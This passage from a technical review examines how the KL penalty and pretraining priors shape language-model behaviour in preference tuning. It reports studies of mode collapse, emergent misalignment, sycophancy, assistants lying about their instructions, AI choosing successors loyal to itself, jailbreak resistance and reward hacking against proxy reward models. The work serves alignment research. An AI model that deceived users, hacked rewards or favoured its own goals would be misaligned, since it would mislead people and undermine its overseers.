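Fully matching the raters was not the best setting, and Slocum and colleagues suggest that label noise may be one reason. The dataset's raters disagree 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement may be error. If so, favoring the majority cancels out mistakes, as a vote does. Xiao and colleagues also want the model to match raters only on prompts where the answer depends on opinion. A model should not give a false answer to an arithmetic question 10% of the time just because 10% of raters chose it.

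### When collapse is the correct optimum

Korbak and colleagues argued in 2022 that the KL penalty prevents a model from collapsing onto one response. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025, published at ICLR 2026) that a collapsed model is often the optimum of the regularized objective. Both claims follow from the same formula.

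At any β above zero, every response the reference can produce keeps some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this and concludes that the optimum cannot collapse. But that probability can be too small to matter. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, two answers are equally likely under the reference and differ in reward by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which they describe as common, the higher-reward answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

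If ten answers are equally likely under the reference and have rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, the best answer gets 15% of the probability at β = 1, 63% at β = 0.1 and 99.995% at β = 0.01. The worst gets 6% at β = 1 and about 10⁻³⁹ at β = 0.01. At small β the optimum is in practice a single response, though Korbak's group is right that the penalty keeps it from being exactly that.

When a rarer answer has a higher reward, β determines which of the two dominates. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, the answer more common under the reference scored 0.75 and the rarer one scored 1. The log-probabilities under the reference were −4.05 and −5.95. The two are equally likely at the optimum when

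β = (1 − 0.75) / (−4.05 + 5.95) ≈ 0.13

In training runs, the common answer was more likely at β = 0.15 and the rare one at β = 0.10, as predicted. Lowering β can thus increase variety before reducing it. Here the two answers' probabilities move closer together as β falls toward 0.13 and further apart below that.

### The direction of the penalty

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead attributes collapse to reverse KL's tendency to settle on one mode, and recommends approximating forward KL. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) also proposes using other divergences. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a flexible model trained to completion can reproduce a target with several modes with either reverse or forward KL, so the shape of the target matters more.

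Changing the direction of the penalty also changes the target. If the penalty is β · KL(π_ref ‖ π), the optimum is

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Equally rewarded answers again keep their reference ratio. Unequal ones separate more slowly than under the usual penalty. When the reference favors A by 90 to 10 and raters favor B by 60 to 40, A's share is 22% at β = 0.1 and 11% at β = 0.05, compared with 14% and 0.3% under the usual penalty. At β = 0.001 it is only 0.2%, so a forward penalty can still specify a concentrated target.

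Xiao and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion for a broad family of divergences that includes both directions. Replacing one divergence with another changes how rewards affect the odds, but the reference model's bias remains.

### Rescaling the reward

If the target is the problem, a developer can choose another one. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). They set a threshold for a good answer and pick as the anchor z the good answer that the reference finds most probable. Every good answer y then receives the reward

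r(z) + β · [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

The second term gives answers that are less likely than z under the reference model a bonus that exactly cancels the difference. If coffee and tea are both good answers and the reference model makes coffee 9 times as likely, tea gets a bonus of 0.22 at β = 0.1, and the two answers have the same probability at the optimum. Answers below the threshold keep their original rewards.

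The method makes good answers equally likely, whereas Xiao and colleagues want the odds of those answers to match the raters' preferences. It removes differences in reward above the threshold, along with any sensible preference the reference model had among good answers. The bonus also grows without limit as an answer becomes rarer, so a strange text that wrongly passes the threshold could earn a very high reward.

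*SAGE*, a method from 2026, instead reshapes the reference distribution at points where several lines of reasoning seem plausible, to encourage the less common ones. It still uses a reference because removing it can lead a model to exploit flaws in the reward.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on a task with two equally good answers. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random and rewarded either number if the format was correct. With ordinary rewards, all but one of the runs across a range of β ended up producing only one of the numbers. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers at nearly equal rates and still learned the format.

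The gains were smaller on open-ended questions. After training Qwen3-1.7B on real user prompts, they counted how many distinct kinds of answer it gave in ten attempts:

| Model | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity | Reward from a separate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 4.01 | 0.220 | 1.17 |
| GRPO | 3.96 | 0.193 | 1.32 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 4.14 | 0.186 | 1.45 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 4.62 | 0.193 | 1.60 |

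The standard errors for distinct answers are about 0.25, so only the forward version shows a gain that is likely to be more than noise. Semantic diversity, which measures how far apart the answers are in meaning, was no higher than with GRPO. GRPO had barely reduced the number of distinct answers, so there was little lost variety to recover in this test.

### Training can collapse further than its target

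The experiment with 1 and 2 also shows collapse that the target cannot explain. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the optimum keeps the starting model's preference for 1. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, but some settled on 2.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a way this can happen. They analyze a simplified model with a separate adjustable score for each outcome and follow the exact gradient of the average reward. For outcomes i and j with probabilities p, the log-ratio changes at the rate

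p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

where a is an outcome's reward minus the current average. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 60% and 20%, the remaining 20% goes to wrong answers, and only correct answers earn a reward of 1. Then a is 0.2 for both correct answers, but the gradient raises the common one's score three times as fast. Its lead grows, which speeds up its growth further. Random variation in which answer the model samples early in training can start the same process.

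Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable when training maximizes average reward, and that a KL penalty only opposes it. However, their equation leaves out the penalty. With the penalty included, training in this simplified model stops at the tilted distribution. When β is small, the pull toward that distribution is weak, and a run can collapse long before the penalty has much effect.

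Their remedy is to divide each reward by the share of sampled responses with the same outcome. Outcomes then no longer gain from being common, and without a KL penalty, each outcome's probability should end up proportional to its reward. On a grid task with four equally good regions, this reduced the distance to the desired distribution from 0.028 with GRPO to 0.003. Unlike a bonus for rare texts, the correction applies to outcomes, so different wordings of the same answer count together. Software must therefore recognize when two responses have the same outcome, which is easy when the answer is a number but hard when it is an essay.

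### What happens when β varies

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) states the usual expectation that a small β reduces diversity and a large β keeps it near the reference model's level. The few experiments that vary β disagree.

In 2023, researchers trained LLaMA 7B with PPO to summarize Reddit posts, using β values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. They drew 16 summaries of each post and measured how much the wording and meaning varied. Larger values of β led to less varied and generally worse summaries. In theory, variety should have increased between β = 0.05 and β = 1, because the optimal model is closer to the reference when β is larger, and the reference, a supervised model, wrote much more varied summaries than the model tuned at β = 0.05. Since quality also fell, the cause was probably something other than the intended trade-off, such as unstable training. The researchers did not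 report how far each model moved from the reference, so the cause remains unclear.

Xiao and colleagues' runs with the standard KL penalty suggest the opposite. As β rose from 0.1 to 1, the entropy of Llama-2-7B's output increased from 0.92 to 1.05 and its divergence from the reference model fell from 0.05 to 0.01. These figures, which appear to be averages per token, fit the Bayesian prediction, but entropy per token can rise without the output containing more views.

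*AGPO* (2026) reports a newer sweep on mathematics, with β at 0, 0.0005 and 0.001. It measures coverage as the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct, which depends on the model keeping some probability on unusual approaches. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, coverage on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, was 76.8%, 76.4% and 76.6% respectively. On the other four tests, coverage varied by less than one percentage point.

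This result provides little evidence about stronger regularization. Both nonzero settings are so weak that they have almost the same target, the reference model restricted to correct answers. *AGPO* also learns mainly by penalizing wrong answers, which its developers say makes it less dependent on a KL penalty than GRPO or PPO. Ordinary GRPO might respond differently over the same range of β.

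## A prior over outputs and a prior over characters

In Blank and colleagues' experiments, DPO made a model more sycophantic even though the data contained almost no comparisons of that behaviour. The calculations so far do not explain this, because they give each prompt its own prior over responses. Under that assumption, behaviour on a prompt should not change if every response to it earns the same reward. Nor should it change on a prompt that never appears in training, since the objective has no term for it.

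A second Bayesian account places the prior over characters instead of responses, and treats training as evidence about which character the assistant is. The two accounts make different predictions about prompts outside the training data, and only the first gives β a definite role. They are easy to confuse because pretraining supplies the prior in both.

### Training examples as evidence about a character

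In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) start from the premise that to predict a novel, a speech or a forum thread well, a base model has to simulate the people who speak in it. They call these simulated characters personas. On their account, pretraining produces a distribution over personas, and post-training narrows down which of them the assistant is. They present this as a statement of older ideas, including those of Hubinger and colleagues on conditioning a predictor.

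Each training example consists of a prompt x and a response y. It raises the probability of characters who would have answered x with y and lowers the probability of the others. In symbols, for a character c:

P(c | examples) ∝ P(c) × P(y₁ | x₁, c) × P(y₂ | x₂, c) × …

To answer a new prompt, the model averages over characters, weighting each by its updated probability. These probabilities still form a distribution, so the conversation can shift them further.

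Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it lived in the nineteenth century, stating for example that the United States has 38 states. To see how this could happen, suppose the model initially assigns a one-in-a-million probability to the assistant being a nineteenth-century writer, and that such a writer would use the archaic name half the time and a modern assistant 1% of the time. Each training example then multiplies the odds of the nineteenth-century writer by 50. The probability of that writer rises to 11% after three examples, 86% after four and 99.7% after five. Answers about the number of states change too, although no example mentions states. If the model instead had a separate prior over responses for each prompt, the same training would change only how it names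 birds.

Two responses that earn the same reward can also have different side effects. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to keep its instructions confidential. The assistant could deny having any instructions or say that it cannot share them. The first reply is a lie, and Marks and colleagues predict that rewarding it would make the assistant more willing to lie elsewhere. The side effects also depend on the prompt. Code with a hidden security flaw is evidence of malice or incompetence if the user wanted ordinary code, but not if the user asked for the flaw. Changing training prompts so that they request the bad behaviour can prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

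The weakness of this account is its flexibility. Marks and colleagues do not estimate the prior probability of any character or how likely each is to give a particular response, so it is hard to derive a prediction before seeing the result. If training on insecure code had left a model's other behaviour unchanged, one could have explained that too, since many people who write such code are careless rather than malicious. The bird-name result is less open to this objection, because few modern writers use those names.

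### What β could mean for characters

This update does not require a KL penalty, so it can happen in supervised fine-tuning, which has none. The prior has influence simply because a character that starts out more probable needs less evidence to prevail. As training data accumulates, the initial odds come to hardly matter, unless the competing characters would give the same answers. The reference model's influence on the tilted distribution does not fade in this way.

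One could still use β to weight the evidence, so that each example counts 1/β times. Developers already roughly control something similar through the learning rate and the number of passes over the data.

A closer analogue of preference tuning supposes that training can change only the weights of the characters, which must be the same for every prompt, and that the penalty applies to those weights. Let p(c) be the initial weight of a character and R_c its average reward over the training prompts. The best new weights are

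q(c) ∝ p(c) · exp(R_c / β)

This is the tilted distribution again, with characters in place of responses. Take a model that is an even mixture of two characters. The candid one agrees with false claims 10% of the time and refuses risky requests 80% of the time. The compliant one agrees 70% of the time and refuses 30% of the time. Training covers only prompts with false claims, where agreeing scores 0.5 lower than correcting. The table shows what happens to both behaviours under each kind of prior:

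| β | Agreement, prior over responses | Refusal, prior over responses | Agreement, prior over characters | Refusal, prior over characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 40% | 55% | 40% | 55% |
| 1 | 29% | 55% | 36% | 59% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 55% | 13% | 78% |
| 0.01 | almost 0% | 55% | 10% | 80% |

With a prior over characters, refusals become more common even though no training prompt involves a risky request. The covariance rule still applies, but the covariance is now taken across characters, so a trait grows if the characters who have it tend to earn more reward on the training prompts. Agreement cannot fall below 10%, the rate of the more candid character, however small β becomes.

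In actual preference tuning, the penalty applies to responses, not characters. At β = 0.1 in this example, the character weights move by 0.50 nats. The responses move by 0.18 nats, counting only whether the model agrees with the false claim, because the two characters often give the same answer. The change in refusals adds nothing to the penalty if training includes no risky requests. A penalty on responses can therefore allow a larger change of character than a penalty on the characters themselves would at the same β.

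### Pretraining on different accounts of AI

The experiments that follow test how well a model's earlier dispositions survive later training, but none of them varies the regularization strength β. Some change the pretraining and keep the later stages fixed, while others compare successive checkpoints from a single pipeline. They can therefore show that the prior matters, but not how its influence depends on β.

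Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. Others were also trained on synthetic articles, stories and lecture transcripts in which AI systems behaved well or badly in high-stakes situations. These documents made up about 1% of the training text. The researchers then gave every model the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO on 270,000 preference pairs, closely following the Olmo 3 recipe.

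The test questions describe a dilemma and offer two actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or to its own. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which the model picks the bad action. The table gives the rates before and after post-training, with a system prompt in the second case that describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The last column shows the factor by which the odds changed:

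| Pretraining text about AI | Base model | After SFT and DPO | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% | × 0.62 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 28% | × 0.86 |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 9% | × 1.0 |
| Well-behaved AI added in the last 1% | 1% | 9% | × 11 |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 21% | × 0.26 |
| Misaligned AI added in the last 1% | 74% | 43% | × 0.27 |

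After identical post-training, the model whose earlier training included documents about well-behaved AI throughout chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. Part of this difference arose because Tice and colleagues wrote the documents around the situations in these questions. But on a second set of questions, for which they wrote no documents, the rates after post-training were 7% and 31%.

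A simple Bayesian calculation does not match the results in detail. If every model faced the same reward gap and the same β, tuning would multiply the odds of the bad action by the same factor for all of them. The factor for the model trained on ordinary web text is 0.62. That factor predicts a final rate of 39% for the model trained on text about misaligned AI throughout, but the actual rate was 21%, lower than that of the model trained on ordinary text. Across the table, the factors range from 0.26 to 11.

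This does not refute the formula for DPO. The comparison also covers supervised fine-tuning, which tends to pull different models toward the same data, as it did in Liu and colleagues' experiments on political opinions. The base models also answered under a different prompt from the tuned ones. Overall, the models converge. The gap in log-odds between the two most extreme base models is 5.7 before post-training and 2.0 after, about a third of the original difference.

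Convergence alone cannot explain why one model finished below the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. The result depends on timing, because models trained on the misaligned documents only late in pretraining finished at 42–43%, above the baseline. The early-exposure model's misalignment rate had also dropped near the end of pretraining, while it was still being trained on the same kind of document, and Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. They had the resources for only one pretraining run per condition, so chance may have played a part.

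The results give mixed support to the idea that traits change together. Training on synthetic documents about well-behaved AI improved answers to dilemmas the documents didn't cover and lowered base models' scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy. It barely affected the five standard personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. Adding fiction with kind AI companions, including a rewritten *Huckleberry Finn*, helped much less than adding documents about the kinds of dilemma being tested. A general improvement in character would probably have spread more widely, although a model of this size may be too weak to generalize from such stories.

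### Biases that follow the pretrained model

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) investigates whether language models get cognitive biases from pretraining or from instruction data. It scores models on 32 biases by comparing their answers to pairs of prompts. A model shows anchoring, for example, if it recommends a larger budget share when the question mentions 74% than when it is given a neutral version of the same question.

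They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its original instruction dataset and on the other's, with three random seeds for each combination. If instruction data determined the biases, models fine-tuned on the same dataset should have had similar scores, whereas if pretraining determined them, models built from the same pretrained model should have had similar scores.

The tuned models resembled each other more when they shared a pretrained model than when they shared instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when a grouping better separates similar items from dissimilar ones. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by pretrained model, 0.028 by instruction data, and 0.014 for random groups. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.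 However, even 0.104 indicates loose grouping, and OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining data.

One result is hard to express as a prior over responses. On a test of whether an argument's believability affects a model's judgment of its logic, the two pretrained models scored close to zero, at 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. After their developers' own fine-tuning, the scores were −0.32 and 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning datasets, most models based on OLMo still scored below zero and most based on T5 above it. The fine-tuned models had inherited a tendency to learn one bias or the other, though the base models' answers to these questions showed almost no sign of it. This fits a prior over some hidden property, which need not be a character.

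These models went through supervised fine-tuning without a KL penalty, so a disposition can persist without one. In the main experiments, though, Itzhak and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, which may have helped preserve the original model even without the penalty. The Llama 2 and Mistral versions, whose developers had trained all the weights, are evidence that this is not the whole explanation.

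### Tracing traits from pretraining to DPO

Researchers can also look for dispositions in a model's internal activations. A persona vector is a direction in those activations that corresponds to a trait. To find one, researchers have the model write text that displays the trait and text that displays its opposite, then subtract the average activations for the second from those for the first. Adding the vector to the activations while the model writes should strengthen the trait.

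Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from successive checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but they could still steer the finished assistant. Post-training had therefore not replaced these early representations.

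Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the effect of the impoliteness vector. The effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors dropped at the DPO stage, and the reinforcement learning that followed reduced them only slightly further. In Apertus, another open model, post-training suppressed the vectors less overall, except the evil vector.

These measurements cover how much a trait increases when researchers add the vector, not how often the model shows the trait on its own. A higher starting rate alone can shrink that increase. This may have happened with Olmo 3, since DPO made the same model give in to challenges more often in Blank and colleagues' test. So the weaker effect of the sycophancy vector after DPO is not evidence that DPO made the model less sycophantic. Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied released checkpoints, each with a single DPO setting, so they could not tell whether another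 β would have suppressed the vectors more or less.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, studied a related question by telling models to answer as a particular kind of person. They changed one attribute of that person, such as risk tolerance, and measured the change in the log-odds between two answers. They did this for 57 attributes before and after each stage of training, then tried to predict the later effects by multiplying all the earlier ones by a single number.

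In three open pipelines, a single multiplier described the changes from DPO much better than those from supervised fine-tuning. Compared with assuming no change, it left 63–97% of the error in the supervised stage and 22–31% in the DPO stage. Supervised fine-tuning changed some effects more than others. In Olmo 3, it strengthened most effects but weakened that of gender. DPO came closer to scaling all effects by the same factor.

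The tilted distribution does not predict this common rescaling without an extra assumption. Tuning adds (r_A − r_B)/β to the log-odds of answer A over answer B. If the reward gap is the same for a cautious persona and a bold one, the difference between their log-odds stays unchanged. A common rescaling therefore means either that DPO's implicit reward depended on the persona or that DPO changed how strongly the model responds to personas in general. Zhou and colleagues studied forced choices in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in longer answers.

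### Writing the character into the training data

If the assistant's character comes from pretraining, developers could try to shape it then. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, had a language model write short first-person comments on about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token training set. Each comment followed a special marker for the assistant and judged the preceding text against a written set of values, called a constitution. They trained some 3-billion-parameter models with the comments spread through pretraining, some with the same comments only in the final stage, and some without comments. All the models then received the same supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations, but no preference tuning.

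The model trained on the comments from the start followed the constitution best. On moral dilemmas that neither the comments nor the fine-tuning targeted, it chose the risky action about 18 percentage points less often than the model trained without comments, and 19 points less often than the one trained on them late. It prioritized truthfulness and justice, while the other two prioritized learning and creativity. In smaller models with a fifth of the pretraining data, the advantages were only about 2 and 4 points, so the timing of the comments seems to matter more at larger scale.

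This benefit on the dilemmas depended on what Minder and colleagues call persona binding. It appeared only when the fine-tuning conversations were in the same voice as the comments, and it mostly disappeared when they used ordinary answers to the same prompts. One explanation, from the persona selection model, is that many characters could have given the ordinary answers, so those answers are weak evidence for the intended character. In another test, the researchers deleted every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with early comments still cited that article at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the model without comments never did.

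Refusals and values could change separately, although a conscientious character might be expected to have both firm refusals and good values. Late comments were enough to make the model resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its refusals. Raising the share of safety examples in fine-tuning from 0% to 60% reduced successful jailbreaks but had little effect on results on the moral dilemmas. When the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusing, all the models lost much of their resistance to jailbreaks, but the models with early comments kept their lead on values. Further training on chemistry texts had a similar effect.

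Minder and colleagues tried only one fairly small round of supervised fine-tuning, which is not enough to support their conclusion that post-training cannot install values a model did not learn in pretraining. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, a larger round followed by DPO cut one model's misalignment rate from 51% to 21%.

### When post-training creates something new

Post-training sometimes produces a behaviour that no character in the pretraining text has, which choosing among those characters cannot do. For example, none of them knows Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so models have to learn it later. Marks and colleagues accept this and describe it as the model learning a new fact about the assistant. They think the strictest version of their account is too strong, because it says that fine-tuning only conditions the original predictor.

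Studies disagree about how much post-training adds. In one, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch, while in another, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data. Most of the internal features that researchers can identify are the same before and after post-training. A small share, under 1% in one study, appear only afterwards, and several of these relate to refusal. The true share could be larger if new features are harder to interpret than old ones.

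Marks and colleagues also report an experiment that fits neither account well. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to decide between two tasks. Heads meant a simple probability problem, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model had to continue the user's text after "it came up", and it gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 variants, the model favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred as an assistant, while its base model usually gave each result about 50%.

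Post-training had rewarded the assistant's replies, not predictions of what users write, so a separate prior for each prompt does not explain why those predictions changed. Selecting a character for the assistant does not explain it either, because the assistant's preferences do not affect how a user's coin lands. The assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues do not think the evidence is enough to tell which.

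New behaviour can also come from switching between characters. Suppose developers train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a character who lies about them, or it might switch, for those questions only, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case, the system would be deceptive although neither character is dishonest, and studying the characters one at a time would not reveal the deception.

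A KL penalty should favour selecting an existing character over creating new behaviour. If the reference model shows a behaviour once in a million responses, making it nearly certain produces a KL divergence of about 14 nats. Switching entirely to a character that already accounts for a tenth of the reference distribution produces at most 2.3 nats. Strong regularization would then tend to limit training to characters the reference model already plays fairly often, and weak regularization would leave more room for new behaviour. None of these experiments tests that prediction. In the reinforcement-learning stages without a penalty, the objective does not discourage new behaviour. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training will give it more opportunity to develop, though they had not noticed their explanatory model becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

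## Over-optimization of an imperfect reward

The Bayesian formula takes the reward as given. In practice, developers train on a proxy reward, an imperfect score such as the output of a reward model fitted to limited data. To study the consequences, researchers compare the proxy with a gold reward, a better score that the policy never trains on. Lowering β gives the proxy more weight relative to the reference model. If the proxy is roughly right about common responses but badly wrong about some rare ones, lowering β should first raise gold reward and then reduce it. Over-optimization occurs when proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward stays flat or falls.

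### Why gold reward should rise and then fall

Suppose that 10% of the reference model's responses are good and score 1 on both rewards. Another 0.1% are confident nonsense that the proxy overrates, with a proxy reward of 2 and a gold reward of −1. All other responses score 0 on both. At the optimum, the averages are:

| β | KL from reference, nats | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Share of overrated responses |
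|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 3% |
| 0.35 | 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 1.56 | −0.19 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 2.00 | −0.99 | 99.5% |

Gold reward peaks near β = 0.35. By the covariance rule, as β decreases, gold reward rises only while its covariance with the proxy is positive under the current tilted distribution. That covariance is positive in the reference model, where most high-scoring responses are good, but turns negative once overrated responses become common enough. In this example, the damage requires a divergence of a few nats from the reference model, but heavy-tailed errors in the proxy can cause damage at much smaller divergences.

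Optimizing a flawed proxy does not always make gold reward peak and then decline. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and noise are both normally distributed, gold reward keeps rising as β falls, but more slowly than proxy reward. When the noise has the same variance as the gold reward, gold reward rises half as much as proxy reward. A decline in gold reward therefore requires errors that are worse among high-scoring responses than among typical ones.

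### Measuring the peak

Asking people to judge every checkpoint of many training runs would be expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

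They plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. With R as the gain in average gold reward, these formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-N: R = d (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and on the proxy. The a·d term is the square-root law that normally distributed rewards produce. Gao and colleagues attribute the b term mainly to proxies failing on responses unlike those they were trained on. Under the best-of-N formula, gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at four times the peak's divergence. Under the reinforcement-learning formula, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right very close to the reference model.

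Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

Larger proxies had a smaller b, which moves the peak higher and farther from the reference model. In reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for proxies of every size. The location of the peak is very sensitive to b. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.35 raises the divergence at the peak from 20 to 41 nats. More preference data also helped, although proxies of all sizes did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The size of the policy mattered less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, though the larger one gained less from optimization.

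Results for individual prompts are much noisier than the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a 12-million-parameter proxy selected "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected an answer about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy reward but a gold reward of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 selected an answer about potholes, which had a higher gold reward than the sponge answer. The gold model is also flawed, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup cannot detect a mismatch between gold reward and what people want. If both models overrate agreement with the user, for example, growing sycophancy would count as an improvement.

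### A penalty that acts like early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. In a separate set of runs, they varied the penalty, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. Stronger penalties made the divergence level off earlier, but gold reward at any given divergence was about the same whatever the penalty. The penalty therefore had the same effect on gold reward as stopping an unpenalized run early.

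Penalized runs did achieve more proxy reward at a given divergence, as the Bayesian formula predicts. The tilted distribution maximizes the regularized objective, so no policy at the same distance from the reference has a higher average proxy reward. The formula does not imply the same for gold reward. In these runs the additional proxy reward brought no measurable gain in gold reward, so the gap between the two was larger with a penalty than without.

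This weakens the claim that the penalty itself selects better behaviour. On this evidence, the penalty limits how far the model moves from the reference model, and a developer could get the same gold reward by training without the penalty and stopping at the right point. Either way, the developer needs an independent measure of quality to find that point, because the proxy reward keeps rising past it.

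Gao and colleagues mostly used default settings and had seen signs that the result depends on them. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself, which slows the drift away from the starting model even in their unpenalized runs.

The result also concerns only average gold reward, and two models with different dispositions can have the same average. If the proportions of equally rewarded behaviours drift by chance, only the penalized objective pulls them back toward those of the reference model. Early stopping and a penalty might therefore give equally good answers on average while preserving different habits, but Gao and colleagues did not measure this.

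### When the penalty does more than stop training

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found an advantage for the penalty even with early stopping. They trained Qwen 2.5 models to follow instructions, using a reward model fitted to preferences from GPT-4.1 Nano, and stopped each run early according to its win rate during training. GPT-4.1 Nano then compared the models' answers with reference answers:

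| Model size | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

If the penalty only stopped training early, the two middle columns should be about equal. They may differ because this group's algorithm makes a single update per batch of responses and so lacks PPO's limit on policy changes. The comparison is not quite even, because the researchers tuned the penalty's strength and an unpenalized run has no equivalent setting. They also did not compare the models in this table at matched divergences, so the penalty may have helped by making training more stable rather than by producing a better policy at each divergence.

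The last column comes from runs with no KL penalty. Gradient regularization instead penalizes large gradients, which steers training toward policies whose reward barely changes when the weights change slightly. Ackermann and colleagues argue that sharp peaks in the proxy reward are often errors, so avoiding them keeps the policy where the proxy is accurate.

They also tested reference resets, which periodically replace the reference model with the current one. Resets can produce considerably higher gold reward than a single round with a lower β, even though the two are equivalent at the optimum. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model won 62% of comparisons with reference summaries after training with a carefully tuned β, and 78% with resets. No single β matched the resets in that test, although a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gained nothing from them.

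In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) varied β on nearly the same task. Gold reward collapsed at β = 0.001, while at β = 0.01 it peaked at a divergence of about 100 nats and then fell. By that point the proxy was inaccurate on the policy's own responses, and its accuracy dropped toward 50%, the level of guessing, as the divergence grew.

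Their own method gives less weight to a response when a small change in the reward model would reverse whether training encourages or discourages it. At the same β of 0.01, it raised the final win rate from 21% to 60% with much less divergence. The penalty was still necessary, because gold reward collapsed at β = 0.001 even with this method. The sweep did not go above 0.01, and Ackermann and colleagues reached 62% with a tuned penalty, which suggests that a better choice of β might have closed much of the gap. Still, at a fixed β, the direction in which training moved the model strongly affected the result.

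For a similar reason, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as a last-resort hedge. The penalty limits the damage from a flawed proxy without repairing the flaw. New labels can partly repair it. Gao and colleagues estimate that replacing the proxy k times, at equal intervals of d, would add b·d·log k to the final gold reward, assuming a and b stay the same for each new proxy.

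### Over-optimization without a reward model

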